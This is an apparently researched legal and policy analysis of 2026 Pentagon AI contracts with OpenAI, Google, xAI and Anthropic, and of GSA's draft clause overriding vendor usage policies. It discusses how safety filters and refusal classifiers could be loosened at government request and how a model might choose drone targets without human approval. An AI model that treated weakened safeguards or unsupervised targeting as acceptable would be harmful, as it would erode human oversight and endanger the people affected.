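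Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the clause "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". That may be slightly too strong, because both parties signed the clause, and Google could use it as evidence of what they intended if another part of the contract were ambiguous. But it would be a poor basis for claiming that the Department had broken a promise.

The clause is also ambiguous about what the words on human oversight qualify. They may apply only to autonomous weapons, in which case the clause discourages all domestic mass surveillance, or they may also allow such surveillance with appropriate oversight. Google's public statement on the deal has the same ambiguity. Under either reading, the word "appropriate" lets the Department judge whether its own oversight is sufficient, as the directive on autonomous weapons does.

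Google's wording is broader than OpenAI's in one respect. It expressly includes "target selection", so it covers a model that picks targets even if another system flies the drone and fires.

Under the agreement, Google also has no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions. In theory Google could still object to an unlawful one, but the Department would be the first to decide whether it was unlawful. It is unclear from the report whether Google could end the contract over a use it had agreed "should not" happen. Google must also help adjust its filters if the government asks, so its technical safeguards may not make up for the weak wording.

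Google has defended the deal as a responsible way to support national security, and told Reuters that it remains committed to the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* describes the deal as having no carve-outs for those uses. If the quoted clause is accurate, the contract does mention them, but in words that may not bind the Department.

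Even less is known about xAI's contract. Axios' *Anthropic says Pentagon's "final offer" is unacceptable* (2026) reported that the company had signed for classified work under the "all lawful purposes" standard, and The Next Web described the deal as having no apparent restrictions. On present evidence, the only contractual limit on the Department's use of Grok is the law, but neither source quotes the contract, which might contain unreported limits.

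### Anthropic's two prohibitions

The two limits that Anthropic kept, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, apply even where the law would allow the activity. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the federal appeals court in Washington, an addendum for government users barred the use of Claude "in connection with" either activity. That phrase could cover work that supports a weapon as well as work that controls one.

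These prohibitions also leave some uses open. thezvi notes that "domestic mass surveillance" is not a standard term in American law, and the word "mass" does not specify how many people an analyst may examine. Amodei supports using Claude for lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, so some work involving Americans would have been acceptable. He defines fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both selecting and engaging targets, which excludes a weapon that requires an officer's approval.

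The Department's best argument concerned cases where a flat ban goes too far. In December 2025 it asked whether Claude could launch missiles by itself to shoot down incoming missiles, according to a Semafor report relayed by Gizmodo. Anthropic reportedly told officials to get in touch before doing so, though it was willing to write an exception for missile defence. Michael, the Department's negotiator, later told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Department to call them "in real time" for an exception. A commander with seconds to respond doesn't have time to wait for a company's approval.

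The Department turned this into a claim that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in military operations. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond the usage policies, and Anthropic denies ever asking for such a role. A written exception for missile defence would have solved the practical problem, but Michael did not want to treat missile defence separately. He wrote to Amodei that the Department did not distinguish between defensive and offensive weapons, according to emails from the court record that The Next Web (2026) described.

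OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. On contract wording alone, the claim was wrong when OpenAI made it, because Anthropic's prohibitions applied to lawful uses and OpenAI's mostly did not. The claim makes more sense if OpenAI's technical safeguards count as guardrails, though Amodei dismissed the reported arrangement for them as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo.

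Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, objected that people can't distrust the government's reading of laws and contracts while trusting it to respect Anthropic's restrictions. She is right that any contract depends on some good faith, but the wording affects how much bad faith it would take to get around a limit. To justify profiling thousands of Americans under Anthropic's terms, a government lawyer would have to deny that this was mass surveillance, whereas OpenAI's original terms would only require showing that no law forbade it.

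### "Disregarded at will"

Anthropic's best-known complaint about qualifiers comes from a statement it gave to reporters on 26 February, the day before Hegseth's deadline. The company had received new contract language from the Department overnight, and it said the supposed compromise came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will", as Axios and Fortune (2026) both reported. Amodei's longer public statement that day doesn't include this complaint.

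The statement did not quote the legalese. The best clue is a clause that thezvi attributes to Michael, in an account that relies partly on private sources. In it, the Department promised to ensure "appropriate human oversight" and to keep the ability to override or disable the AI system "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers reportedly considered "as appropriate" an escape hatch. If the Department decided that an override was not appropriate for a weapon, perhaps because an enemy might seize control of it, the Department would no longer have to provide one. If this was the language Anthropic meant, "at will" was a fair description, because the clause did not limit the Department's judgment of what was appropriate.

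The court record broadly supports the complaint, though the district court's account of the negotiations doesn't quote any of the drafts. In emails described by The Next Web, Amodei told Michael that the Department's draft seemed to "completely remove" his red lines. He also said that American law does permit some domestic surveillance. Michael called Anthropic's guardrails "just not workable".

By the end, the main obstacle may have been the analysis of purchased data rather than weapons. thezvi reports that the Department offered to drop most uses of "as appropriate" but insisted on being able to analyse large amounts of third-party and public data on Americans. The news aggregator Coinlive reports that Amodei's leaked memo gave a similar account, in which the Department asked to remove a clause on "bulk acquisition and analysis of data". thezvi doesn't name his private sources, so both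 accounts may come from Anthropic's side.

If they are right, the Department refused to give Anthropic a limit on purchased data and, within days, gave one to OpenAI. Altman said he didn't know what Anthropic had been offered, but that it should have accepted if the terms were the same. The terms may have differed. The exclusion of the intelligence agencies could have made the concession to OpenAI easier to make, and the word "intentionally" gave the Department's lawyers some room for interpretation. The Department was also openly angry with Anthropic by then, so it may have treated the two companies differently for reasons that had little to do with the wording.

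The Department has consistently denied wanting to do what Anthropic feared. On 26 February its spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote in a post reproduced by Finviz that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", and that it did not want to develop weapons that operate without human involvement. He wrote that the Department wanted only to use Claude for all lawful purposes, according to NTD's *Anthropic Rejects Pentagon's Request in AI Safeguards Dispute*.

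Parnell's claim that mass surveillance is illegal is true of mass wiretapping without court orders, but it is doubtful for purchased records, the example in Amodei's statement. If every form of mass surveillance were plainly illegal, a contractual ban would not have stopped the Department from doing anything lawful. Fortune suggested that the dispute might stem from how each side defined "surveillance" and "autonomous".

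The Department's more serious objection was about authority. In his memorandum of 2 March, Michael complained that Anthropic's terms "would constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". This is accurate, and it was the purpose of the terms. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that its concerns were "understandable", but that the Department had other vendors who would never hold "any veto power" over it. On that view, even a better-drafted prohibition would have been unacceptable. Yet Michael wrote to Amodei on 4 March that they were "very close here", so the Department may have been more flexible about wording in private.

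### Two jobs under each text

Suppose the analyst with the purchased location records works for an ordinary Army command rather than an intelligence agency. The records cover every phone in one American city for three months. The analyst wants the model to find people whose movements resemble those of a known foreign agent, then write a profile of each one. A superior has approved the job.

OpenAI's original text probably allows this, because the analyst has a foreign intelligence purpose, the approval arguably makes the monitoring constrained, and the records may not count as private. The amended text probably forbids at least the profiles, because writing up a particular American's movements over three months looks like deliberate tracking with purchased data. Whether it also forbids the initial search of the whole city is less certain, for the reasons Carson gave.

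Under Google's text, the job should not be done if it counts as mass surveillance, but "should not" probably doesn't prevent it. As far as outsiders know, xAI's terms allow the job if it is lawful. Anthropic's prohibition probably forbids it, because Amodei objected to combining scattered records into profiles on a large scale. The Department could argue that this is counterintelligence, which Anthropic supports, so the result would depend on how the addendum defines mass surveillance.

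Suppose a commander sends 50 drones to search a battlefield for enemy vehicles. The drones send video to a model in a distant data centre. The model selects which vehicles to attack, and the drones fire. The commander chose the area and the time, but nobody approves the individual targets.

OpenAI's contract probably allows this if the weapon has passed its tests and the Department's policy accepts the commander's role as enough human judgment. The March amendment doesn't change the result, because it deals only with surveillance. OpenAI says fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device, which its cloud-only deal rules out. Astral Codex Ten answers that a model in the cloud can steer a drone remotely, just as a human pilot can. The published contract wording doesn't forbid this, so the outcome would depend on OpenAI's technical safeguards and its unpublished rights to keep them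 running.

Google's clause covers the model's choice of targets but does not prohibit it if human oversight is "appropriate". Anthropic's prohibition fits the case most directly, since software selects and attacks the targets. The Department might argue that the commander's order kept a human in the loop, but accepting that argument would leave the prohibition covering very little.

| Terms | Could the analyst profile Americans from purchased data? | Could the cloud model choose the drones' targets? | Unpublished terms that could change the answer |
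|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, original text | Probably yes | Probably yes, after testing | OpenAI's rights over its safety stack; definitions |
| OpenAI, as amended on 2 March | Probably no for the profiles; unclear for the search | Probably yes, after testing | The same, plus the wording that excludes intelligence agencies |
| Google, from one press report | Probably yes, though the text advises against it | Probably yes, if the Department finds its oversight appropriate | Most of the contract, including Google's right to terminate |
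| xAI, from press reports | Yes, if lawful | Yes, if lawful | The whole contract |
| Anthropic's two prohibitions | Probably no | No, apart from any agreed exception | The addendum's definitions of mass surveillance and autonomous warfare |
| The Department's last offer to Anthropic, as thezvi reports it | Probably yes | Unclear | The full draft |

The answers about the drones change if an officer has to approve each target before the drones fire. None of these texts, including Anthropic's, clearly forbids strikes approved this way, and the published wording doesn't set a minimum time for reviewing the evidence. An officer who receives 50 proposed targets at once could approve them all almost without reading. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has asked Congress for a "five-second rule". According to Axios, the group argues that a human operator without at least a few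 seconds to think is only a rubber stamp.

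## Who can change the terms after signature?

The answers about the analyst and the drones could change if the terms change. A safeguard can weaken after signature in four ways: the parties can amend the contract, officials can change a law or policy that the contract cites, engineers can adjust the filters around the model, and the developer can rewrite its own usage policy. The Department needs the developer's agreement for some of these changes, but it can make others alone, and the developer may not hear about them.

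### Amending the contract

When the government buys a commercial product or service, its standard terms allow changes to the contract "only by written agreement of the parties" (Federal Acquisition Regulation, clause 52.212-4(c)). If a usage policy is part of such a contract, the Department can't remove it by sending the developer a letter. Hegseth's January order couldn't remove it either, because a vendor that had already signed could refuse the new wording.

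A developer has less protection if it is doing work to the government's own specifications. The usual clause for a fixed-price contract of that kind, 52.243-1, lets the contracting officer (the official who signs for the government) order some changes without the developer's agreement, if they are within the general scope of the contract. For services, the officer can change the description of the work and when and where it is done. The developer can claim more money, but has to keep working while the two sides argue about the claim.

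An officer could probably use that clause to order a developer to run its model on a different network. Using it to delete a ban on domestic surveillance would be hard to justify, because the clause covers the contractor's work rather than limits on the customer. The officer might instead describe the change as a new specification, such as a model that accepts requests the old one refused. The developer would then have to comply and dispute the order later, or refuse and risk default.

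These clause numbers date from before the government began rewriting the regulation in 2025. Agencies started using the new text in stages, so a contract signed in 2026 may number or word the clauses differently, and the version in the contract applies.

The parties to an other transaction agreement set their own rules for amending it. Typically both must sign substantive changes, while the government can make administrative changes alone, such as naming a new payment office. A developer could bargain for an explicit promise that no limit on use will change without its consent. OpenAI has not published the amendment terms of its agreement. Prototype agreements are also temporary. If the Department wants to keep using a model after the prototype stage, it needs a follow-on contract, and the developer has to negotiate its limits again.

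The known amendments of 2026 all needed both signatures. OpenAI and the Department added the sentences on domestic surveillance within days of signing. Google's classified deal was also an amendment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. It extended an existing contract to classified networks and added permission for "any lawful government purpose". According to Arms Control Today, Anthropic rejected modifications that would have removed its safeguards. The Department couldn't impose them, so it moved to drop Anthropic as a supplier.

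### Termination for convenience

The government has less need of a right to rewrite a contract because it can end one. Its standard commercial terms let it cancel all or part of a contract "for its sole convenience", even if the contractor has done nothing wrong. The contractor must then stop work immediately. The government pays for the share of the work already done and for reasonable costs caused by the cancellation, but not for the contractor's expected profit on the rest. Courts rarely overturn such a decision without proof of bad faith or a clear abuse of discretion. The contractor has no matching right to end the contract if the terms no longer suit it.

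If the Department later asks OpenAI to delete the March sentences on surveillance, OpenAI can refuse, and the sentences stay. But if the agreement has the usual termination clause, the Department can then cancel it and give the work to Google or xAI. OpenAI has said publicly that it could terminate the contract if the government violated the terms, but asking for an amendment is not a violation. Astral Codex Ten asked what would prevent the Department from demanding looser restrictions later, as it did with Anthropic, and the published text contains nothing that would.

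The strength of a threat to cancel depends on how much each side needs the other. The awards of July 2025 had ceilings of $200 million, but the government may spend far less, and a large developer could probably do without the money. The Department's position is weaker if only one company's model works on its classified systems, which was roughly the situation when its dispute with Anthropic began. Tom's Hardware reported that when Google signed, the Department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, called avoiding dependence on a single vendor a priority. With more suppliers, the Department can more easily threaten any one of them with cancellation.

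In June, Trump's national security memorandum turned this option into an instruction. It orders agency heads to end contracts, "for default or for convenience", with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The instruction also covers subcontractors, so a developer that supplies its model through a partner isn't exempt. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year but must report each one to the White House within 30 days.

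In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring interprets the memorandum as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Nguyen and Horowitz likewise describe it as largely a response to the fight with Anthropic. Officials will probably apply it that way, but the text is narrower and doesn't mention usage policies. Its closest provision is that no company should have the *capability* to prevent the use of an AI system that the military depends on. A contractual ban without technical enforcement doesn't give a company that capability, as the district court found in Anthropic's case. On a literal reading, then, the memorandum is a bigger threat to a developer's filters than to its contractual prohibitions.

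Termination for default requires a failure to perform, and a developer that insists on a limit the Department agreed to has not failed to perform. An agency that wants to punish such a developer would find termination for convenience much easier to defend.

### Fixed and moving references

The Department can also change a rule that the contract cites without amending the contract. Whether this affects the developer depends on whether the reference is fixed or moving. A fixed reference is to a law or policy as it stood on a particular date, while a moving reference is to whatever version is in force when someone applies the contract.

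Federal contracts often cite standard clauses by number, month and year, and a later edition of a clause doesn't normally apply to a contract that cites an earlier one. But phrases such as "applicable law" usually include later changes in the law, because the government has to obey the law in force on the day it acts.

OpenAI's published text contains both dated and undated references. It cites "DoD Directive 3000.09 (dtd 25 January 2023)" for the duty to test AI before it goes into weapons. The preceding sentence bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and gives no date for those rules. The difference may soon matter, because Trump has ordered the Department to update the directive and then review it every year.

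The Department issued the directive in 2012, amended it in 2017 and replaced it in 2023. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) already had the same human-judgment requirement as the current version, and the next version could keep it too. Senator Ruben Gallego worried that it might not. In a letter to Hegseth a week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026) asked how the Department would prevent friendly fire and civilian deaths if an update sped up the introduction of weapons, shortened testing or reduced human judgment. He wrote that the 90-day deadline and the memorandum's push for rapid deployment raised serious questions about whether anyone had analysed those risks sufficiently.

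Suppose, as he fears, that the new directive drops the human-judgment requirement for weapons that attack vehicles and allows the military to use them after testing only in simulation. The Department then wants OpenAI's model to choose targets for the 50 drones without an officer approving them.

The Department would first rely on its permission to use the system for "all lawful purposes". No statute forbids the attack, and the new directive allows it.

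OpenAI would point to the ban on independently directing autonomous weapons. But that ban applies only where a law or policy requires human control, and the Department's lawyers would look for the requirement in the policy now in force. They wouldn't find one. The ban would still be in the contract, word for word, but it would no longer cover these drones. (It may never have covered them, since the 2023 directive asks for human judgment rather than control.)

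The testing requirement would still apply because OpenAI's contract states it in full. AI in such systems must undergo "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" to ensure that it works "in realistic environments before deployment". The Department couldn't rely on simulation alone without breaching that requirement, even if the new directive allowed it. OpenAI would have a good argument for delaying the drones until the Department had tested them properly.

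OpenAI might go further and argue that, by citing the 2023 directive by date, the contract preserves all of it, including the human-judgment standard and the approval by senior officials. This argument is harder to win because a federal appeals court held in *Northrop Grumman Information Technology v. United States* (2008) that a contract must communicate clearly that it incorporates an outside document. OpenAI's sentence begins "Per DoD Directive 3000.09" and then describes a duty to test, so the natural reading is that the directive is the source of that one duty.

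Even if OpenAI won, the old directive would apply with its exceptions, including the deputy secretary's power to waive senior review. The Department must now notify Congress of any such waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service, but that notice doesn't go to developers. Old procedures can also become impossible to follow, because the Department of Defense's 2023 directive assigns tasks to named offices and a working group, which a new version could abolish.

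| Wording in OpenAI's agreement | Likely kind of reference | Effect of a looser Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| "all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law" | Moving | Continues to permit whatever the law permits |
| "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | Moving | The ban covers fewer weapons, or none |
| "DoD Directive 3000.09 (dtd 25 January 2023)" | Fixed | The testing duty stays |
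| "applicable DoD directives requiring a defined foreign intelligence purpose" | Moving | None, but a change to the intelligence directives would matter |
| "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" | A ban in its own words, though "consistent with applicable laws" comes before it | None |

### Are today's standards locked in?

OpenAI claims much more than this. In its FAQ, it says the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so use of its systems must meet current standards even if the government changes the law or the Department's policies. OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan said the company intended "all lawful use" to mean use that was lawful at the time of signing.

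Astral Codex Ten calls that interpretation highly non-standard and reports that an expert in national security law its writers consulted was very sceptical of it. The writers' main objection is that the opening permission has no date and later clauses don't automatically override it. They accept that the directive has a date, but think this would at best produce a contradiction if the law changed.

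The objection is right about the opening permission but isn't decisive for the testing duty. Courts try to read the parts of a contract together, and they can do so here because a general permission doesn't contradict a specific condition. The Department may use the model for anything lawful, but must test it first if the use involves a weapon.

The date on the directive causes OpenAI a different problem, because it shows that the drafters knew how to tie a reference to a particular version of a policy. A court could reasonably conclude that drafters who dated the directive but not "Department policy" in the sentence before meant to treat the two differently. Mulligan's account of what OpenAI intended would help only if the words were ambiguous, and even then a court would ask whether the Department shared that intention.

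The references to surveillance law don't clearly fix a version of the law either. The year in "FISA Act of 1978" identifies the statute rather than a version of it. The 1978 text didn't include Section 702, so nobody can have meant to freeze that version. OpenAI signed two months before Section 702 was due to expire. On OpenAI's reading, the contract would still require the Department to follow the February rules on searching Americans' messages even if Congress later loosened them. On the ordinary reading, the Department would only have to follow current law.

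The claim holds for weapons testing but is doubtful for almost everything else that depends on outside law. The March amendment is stronger because its ban on domestic surveillance is written into the contract itself. If Congress loosened the legal limits on this surveillance, the contract would still forbid it, unless the ban's opening words, "consistent with applicable laws", make it depend on whatever the law is at the time.

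Fixed references have a drawback for developers too. If Congress passed one of the pending bills on human authorisation for lethal strikes, a purely fixed reference would leave the stricter rule out of the contract, and the developer would have to rely on the statute. A careful drafter would ask for the rules at signing plus any later change that makes them stricter. OpenAI's FAQ describes something like this, but the published clauses don't contain such wording.

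### Policies that change quietly

A contract term tied to a policy that can change is riskier when the developer can't see the changes. In April 2026 the military revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it publicly. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The new doctrine envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. It isn't classified, but only the 2018 edition is available to the public.

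The chapter is about the future and doesn't show that the Department has begun using such systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. But the change shows that the Department can rewrite an important policy document two months after signing a contract that relies on "Department policy", and that a developer might learn of it from a journalist.

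Officials can also keep a prohibition and give someone the power to waive it. The Department of Homeland Security did this with its AI directive, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The department's chief AI officer can now waive any requirement in the directive, including the list of prohibited uses, if the exception is consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy. The officer must document the reasons. If a contract barred only the uses that such a directive prohibits, one official could waive the prohibition for a particular project without amending the contract or the directive.

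Some policies may never have been binding. In 2021 the Pentagon issued a memo with six tenets for responsible AI, on matters such as oversight and real-time monitoring. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten military AI projects. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, calling the document "a memo", "not a department instruction". Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But a developer whose contract relies on what "Department policy requires" would struggle to enforce a policy that the Department's own staff treat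 as optional.

### Adjusting the filters

Google's reported agreement provides a more direct way to change safeguards, because it requires Google to help modify its safety settings and filters at the government's request. Tom's Hardware and Axios both described this requirement, relying on The Information's report.

Suppose Google runs a classifier that scores each request from 0 to 1 on how likely it is to involve profiling Americans in bulk, and blocks any request that scores above 0.7. An official asks Google to raise the threshold to 0.95. Google does so, and most of an analyst's previously blocked requests now go through. The contract's advice against domestic mass surveillance is unchanged. The new threshold didn't require an amendment because Google agreed to such adjustments when it signed the contract.

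The public would also find a changed threshold harder to discover than a contract amendment, which a journalist can request and a court can read. The only record of the change may be an entry in an engineering log on a classified network.

The reported terms don't specify how far Google's duty to help extends. "Help" might mean giving technical advice or doing whatever the official asks. The duty might cover only the filters around Gemini, or it might also require Google to retrain a model that refuses too often. Google might be entitled to object when a request would defeat the limits in the contract, though this is less likely because it has no veto over lawful operations.

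OpenAI says that it has "full discretion" over its safety stack. If so, it can tighten or loosen a classifier on its own. Tightening one could block uses that the contract permits, and the Department could privately ask OpenAI to loosen one. This discretion doesn't require OpenAI to keep its safeguards, though OpenAI promises on its website not to deploy without guardrails. OpenAI hasn't published the term that gives it this discretion.

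The June memorandum conflicts with that discretion. It directs national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable or degrade a system the military relies on, or materially modify one without the government's knowledge and approval. A new classifier that blocked a whole category of military requests could count as disabling, degrading or materially modifying a system. Routine updates might also need approval, since updating a model can change what it refuses.

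The memorandum is an order to agencies, so it doesn't amend the contract OpenAI signed three months earlier. Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's policies to become contract requirements. The Department would normally need OpenAI's signature to add them to the existing contract, but it could threaten termination to get that signature.

### Rewriting the developer's own policy

A developer can change the policy on its website at any time. Whether the change affects a government customer depends on how the contract refers to the policy. If the contract attaches the policy as it stood at signing, later versions don't change the contract. Many commercial licences instead say that the vendor may update its terms and that customers accept the update by continuing to use the product.

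A developer generally can't add a ban on target selection to an existing federal contract by publishing a new usage policy. Under the standard commercial clause, a change to the terms needs written agreement. Before the current rewrite of procurement rules, the General Services Administration's rules for commercial licences let a vendor make minor updates alone, but both sides had to sign any change that altered the government's rights or obligations, raised prices or reduced the level of service.

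Loosening a policy is much easier than tightening it. If a developer tells an agency it will no longer enforce a restriction, the agency has no reason to object. OpenAI and Google did not need any customer's consent to drop their earlier public bans on military work.

A company's policy has more force before the company signs a contract. In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms. Google officially cited a lack of resources, but Tom's Hardware reports that internal records reviewed by Bloomberg showed the decision followed an ethics review. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which analysed drone footage, after about 4,000 employees signed a petition. Palantir took over the work. These decisions kept Google out of the two projects but did not restrict what the Department could do with another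 company's technology.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage catastrophic risks from its own models, shows how quickly a company can revise even a central public promise. In the first version, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training or deployment if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, it no longer promised to pause in every such case. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

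There is a reasonable argument for the change. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the most capable models may come from companies that take fewer precautions. But pausing is also most likely to hurt a developer when it faces competition, so a promise to pause with this exception offers little assurance when people would most want to rely on it.

Two days after the new version of its scaling policy took effect, Anthropic publicly refused to give up its limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare. These decisions are consistent because the scaling policy governs how Anthropic develops and releases models, while the limits restrict what customers do with them. The policy and the limits also differed legally. Anthropic could rewrite the scaling policy on its own, but if an agency had made the 2023 version a binding contract term, Anthropic would have needed that agency's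 signature to drop the promise from the contract.

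## Can one standard clause override every vendor's terms?

A developer's usage policy can be part of a government contract and still have no effect if another part of the contract outranks it. An order-of-precedence clause ranks the documents in a contract, and the higher-ranked document prevails if two conflict. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA) proposed a standard clause that would have outranked the policies of every AI vendor selling through its contracts and let agencies use the vendors' models for any lawful purpose. GSA later dropped the lawful-purpose wording but still ranked the clause above vendors' policies.

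### How a contract ranks its documents

Under the government's standard commercial terms, the "schedule of supplies/services", which lists what the government is buying, ranks first. Software licence agreements rank fourth, and GSA (2018) kept them there when it revised its own version of those terms. A usage policy usually comes with the licence, so it ranks fourth too.

The ranking matters only when two documents conflict. Suppose a vendor's policy forbids tracking individuals, and the list of purchases includes only "access to a chatbot". The analyst with the purchased location records can't use that list to override the ban, because an agency can use a chatbot without tracking individuals. If the list instead included "tracking suspected foreign agents through commercial location data", the ban would defeat the purpose of the purchase, and the list would prevail.

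Federal contracts also cancel some commercial terms. Software licences often require the customer to cover the vendor's legal losses without limit. Federal officials can't promise this because the Anti-Deficiency Act stops them from committing money that Congress hasn't provided. GSA's standard commercial clause therefore makes such a promise unenforceable, even if an official has clicked "I agree". Another standard clause, GSA's *Commercial Supplier Agreements–Unenforceable Clauses* (2018), automatically writes government terms into the vendor's agreement. One requires the vendor to keep performing while it pursues a claim that the government broke the agreement.

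These rules mostly deal with terms that clash with federal law or procedure. No law stops an agency from promising not to use a model for surveillance, so a usage restriction properly included in the contract would normally remain in force under these rules. GSA's March draft would have overridden such restrictions as well.

### What the March draft would have done

GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the draft of clause 552.239-7001 released on 6 March, is mostly about protecting government data. Its lawful-use provision, in a paragraph on intellectual property, requires the contractor to grant the government an "irrevocable" licence to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" until the contract ends. The vendor could not have withdrawn the licence over a use it disliked.

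The licence resembled the "any lawful use" language that Hegseth had ordered for military contracts in January, but it would have covered civilian agencies too. The draft defined "Government" as anyone entitled to buy through GSA under two statutes, one of which lets state and local governments buy information technology from the Multiple Award Schedule. A city police department might therefore have received the same licence.

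The same paragraph of the draft said that the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's or developer's "discretionary policies". The draft didn't define "discretionary". The term would probably cover a filter that a company added because it opposes mass surveillance, but presumably not one that a statute requires. The draft also specified that vendors would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds). A vendor might therefore have had to switch off a classifier that blocked the analyst's request, but could have left in place a refusal that the model had learned in training.

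To make these terms prevail, the draft treated the whole clause as part of the schedule of supplies and services, the highest-ranking document. It also provided that the clause "controls" in any conflict with the policies or commercial agreements of the contractor or a "Service Provider". The draft defined a service provider as any company that directly or indirectly supplies, operates or licenses the AI system without being a party to the contract. This would include a developer whose model an agency buys through a reseller.

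The contractor was responsible for the service provider's compliance. If a reseller had sold a model whose developer forbade tracking individuals, the ban could not have been enforced against the agency, because it conflicted with the lawful-purpose licence. But the ban would still have bound the reseller, which would have had to get the developer to lift it or stop selling the model.

When an agency placed an order, the draft let the two sides agree to revise several paragraphs, including the one with the licence and the bar on refusals. A developer could have asked the agency to add a surveillance ban there, which would have made the ban part of the clause. If the same ban had appeared only in a policy attached to the vendor's quote, the clause would have overridden it. However, the developer would have needed the agency's agreement to the ban for each order.

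Another provision would have allowed the terms to change during the contract. When asked, contractors would have had to make commercial efforts to ensure that their systems followed, "to the maximum extent possible", any AI directives that the White House budget office issued while the contract was running.

### The plan for existing contracts

GSA first intended to add the clause to all new and existing Multiple Award Schedule contracts through an update called Refresh 31, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). In this "mass modification", GSA would have sent every affected vendor the same amendment to sign, with little room to negotiate. The law firm Bradley (2026) warned that vendors would have 60 days to accept or risk losing their contracts.

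GSA originally allowed two weeks for comments. It then extended the deadline to 3 April and moved the clause to the following update, Refresh 32 (GovWin, *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*, 2026). GSA (2026) told vendors that it would consider relevant comments but would not formally respond to them.

In June GSA took a slower route by publishing a revised draft in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and invited comments until 3 August. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) cites the "complexity of the issue" as the reason for seeking feedback before taking further action.

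### What vendors and civil liberties groups objected to

The March draft drew many complaints besides those about the lawful-purpose licence. The Professional Services Council, which represents government contractors, argued that the draft could limit agencies' access to commercial AI and conflicted with the White House's own AI purchasing guidance (PSC, 2026). Vendors also objected to the draft's ban on foreign AI, which covered any component that a non-US entity had made, developed or controlled. Software often contains open-source code from many countries, so few vendors could have been sure that their products complied.

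Its "unbiased AI principles" were unpopular too. They required systems to be neutral and not to favour "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". If an agency ended a contract because the vendor had not followed them, the vendor would have had to pay reasonable costs of shutting the system down.

By August, after GSA had revised the draft, PSC welcomed the narrower licence but still objected to duties that developers of open-weight models couldn't meet. Anyone can download and run these models, often without the developer knowing. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major objections to the clause, including that it might exclude open-source AI. Palantir called on GSA to withdraw the rule.

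*‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) recounts that civil liberties groups, including the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, jointly criticised the unbiased AI principles. They were concerned that officials could use vague rules on ideology to pressure vendors. A lawful-purpose licence with a ban on policy-based refusals would have increased that pressure by removing the vendor's main contractual reason for declining a request.

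GSA later told the trade publication FedScoop that it was acting on feedback and wanted to reduce duplicated compliance work, clarify contractors' obligations and make the clause more commercially workable. Those are plausible reasons for narrowing the licence, but GSA didn't mention the licence in its statement or explain why it had wanted it.

A standard clause would spare an agency difficult negotiations with dozens of vendors over their policies, and officials would know what they may do with any model they buy. But a vendor that seriously objects to one use may withdraw its model from every other use as well. After GSA issued the final version of its clause, the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, still thought parts of it could keep technology companies out of the government market.

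### Did GSA drop the lawful-purpose licence?

GSA's revised draft of 17 June kept an irrevocable licence but deleted the permission to use the model for any lawful purpose, according to the wording quoted in the law firm Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). The licence was now "strictly limited to the specific purposes and scope of work" in the contract or order, and was restricted to the model's commercially available features "unless specified otherwise". Venable described the licence as narrowed, while another firm, Jenner & Block, treated the lawful-purpose provision as removed.

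GSA probably also removed the bar on policy-based refusals. Venable lists the rights under the June licence as operating the model through agreed methods, letting authorised staff and contractors use it, and integrating it with government systems. The list doesn't include a right to answers without policy-based refusals, though GSA could have moved that provision to another part of the clause.

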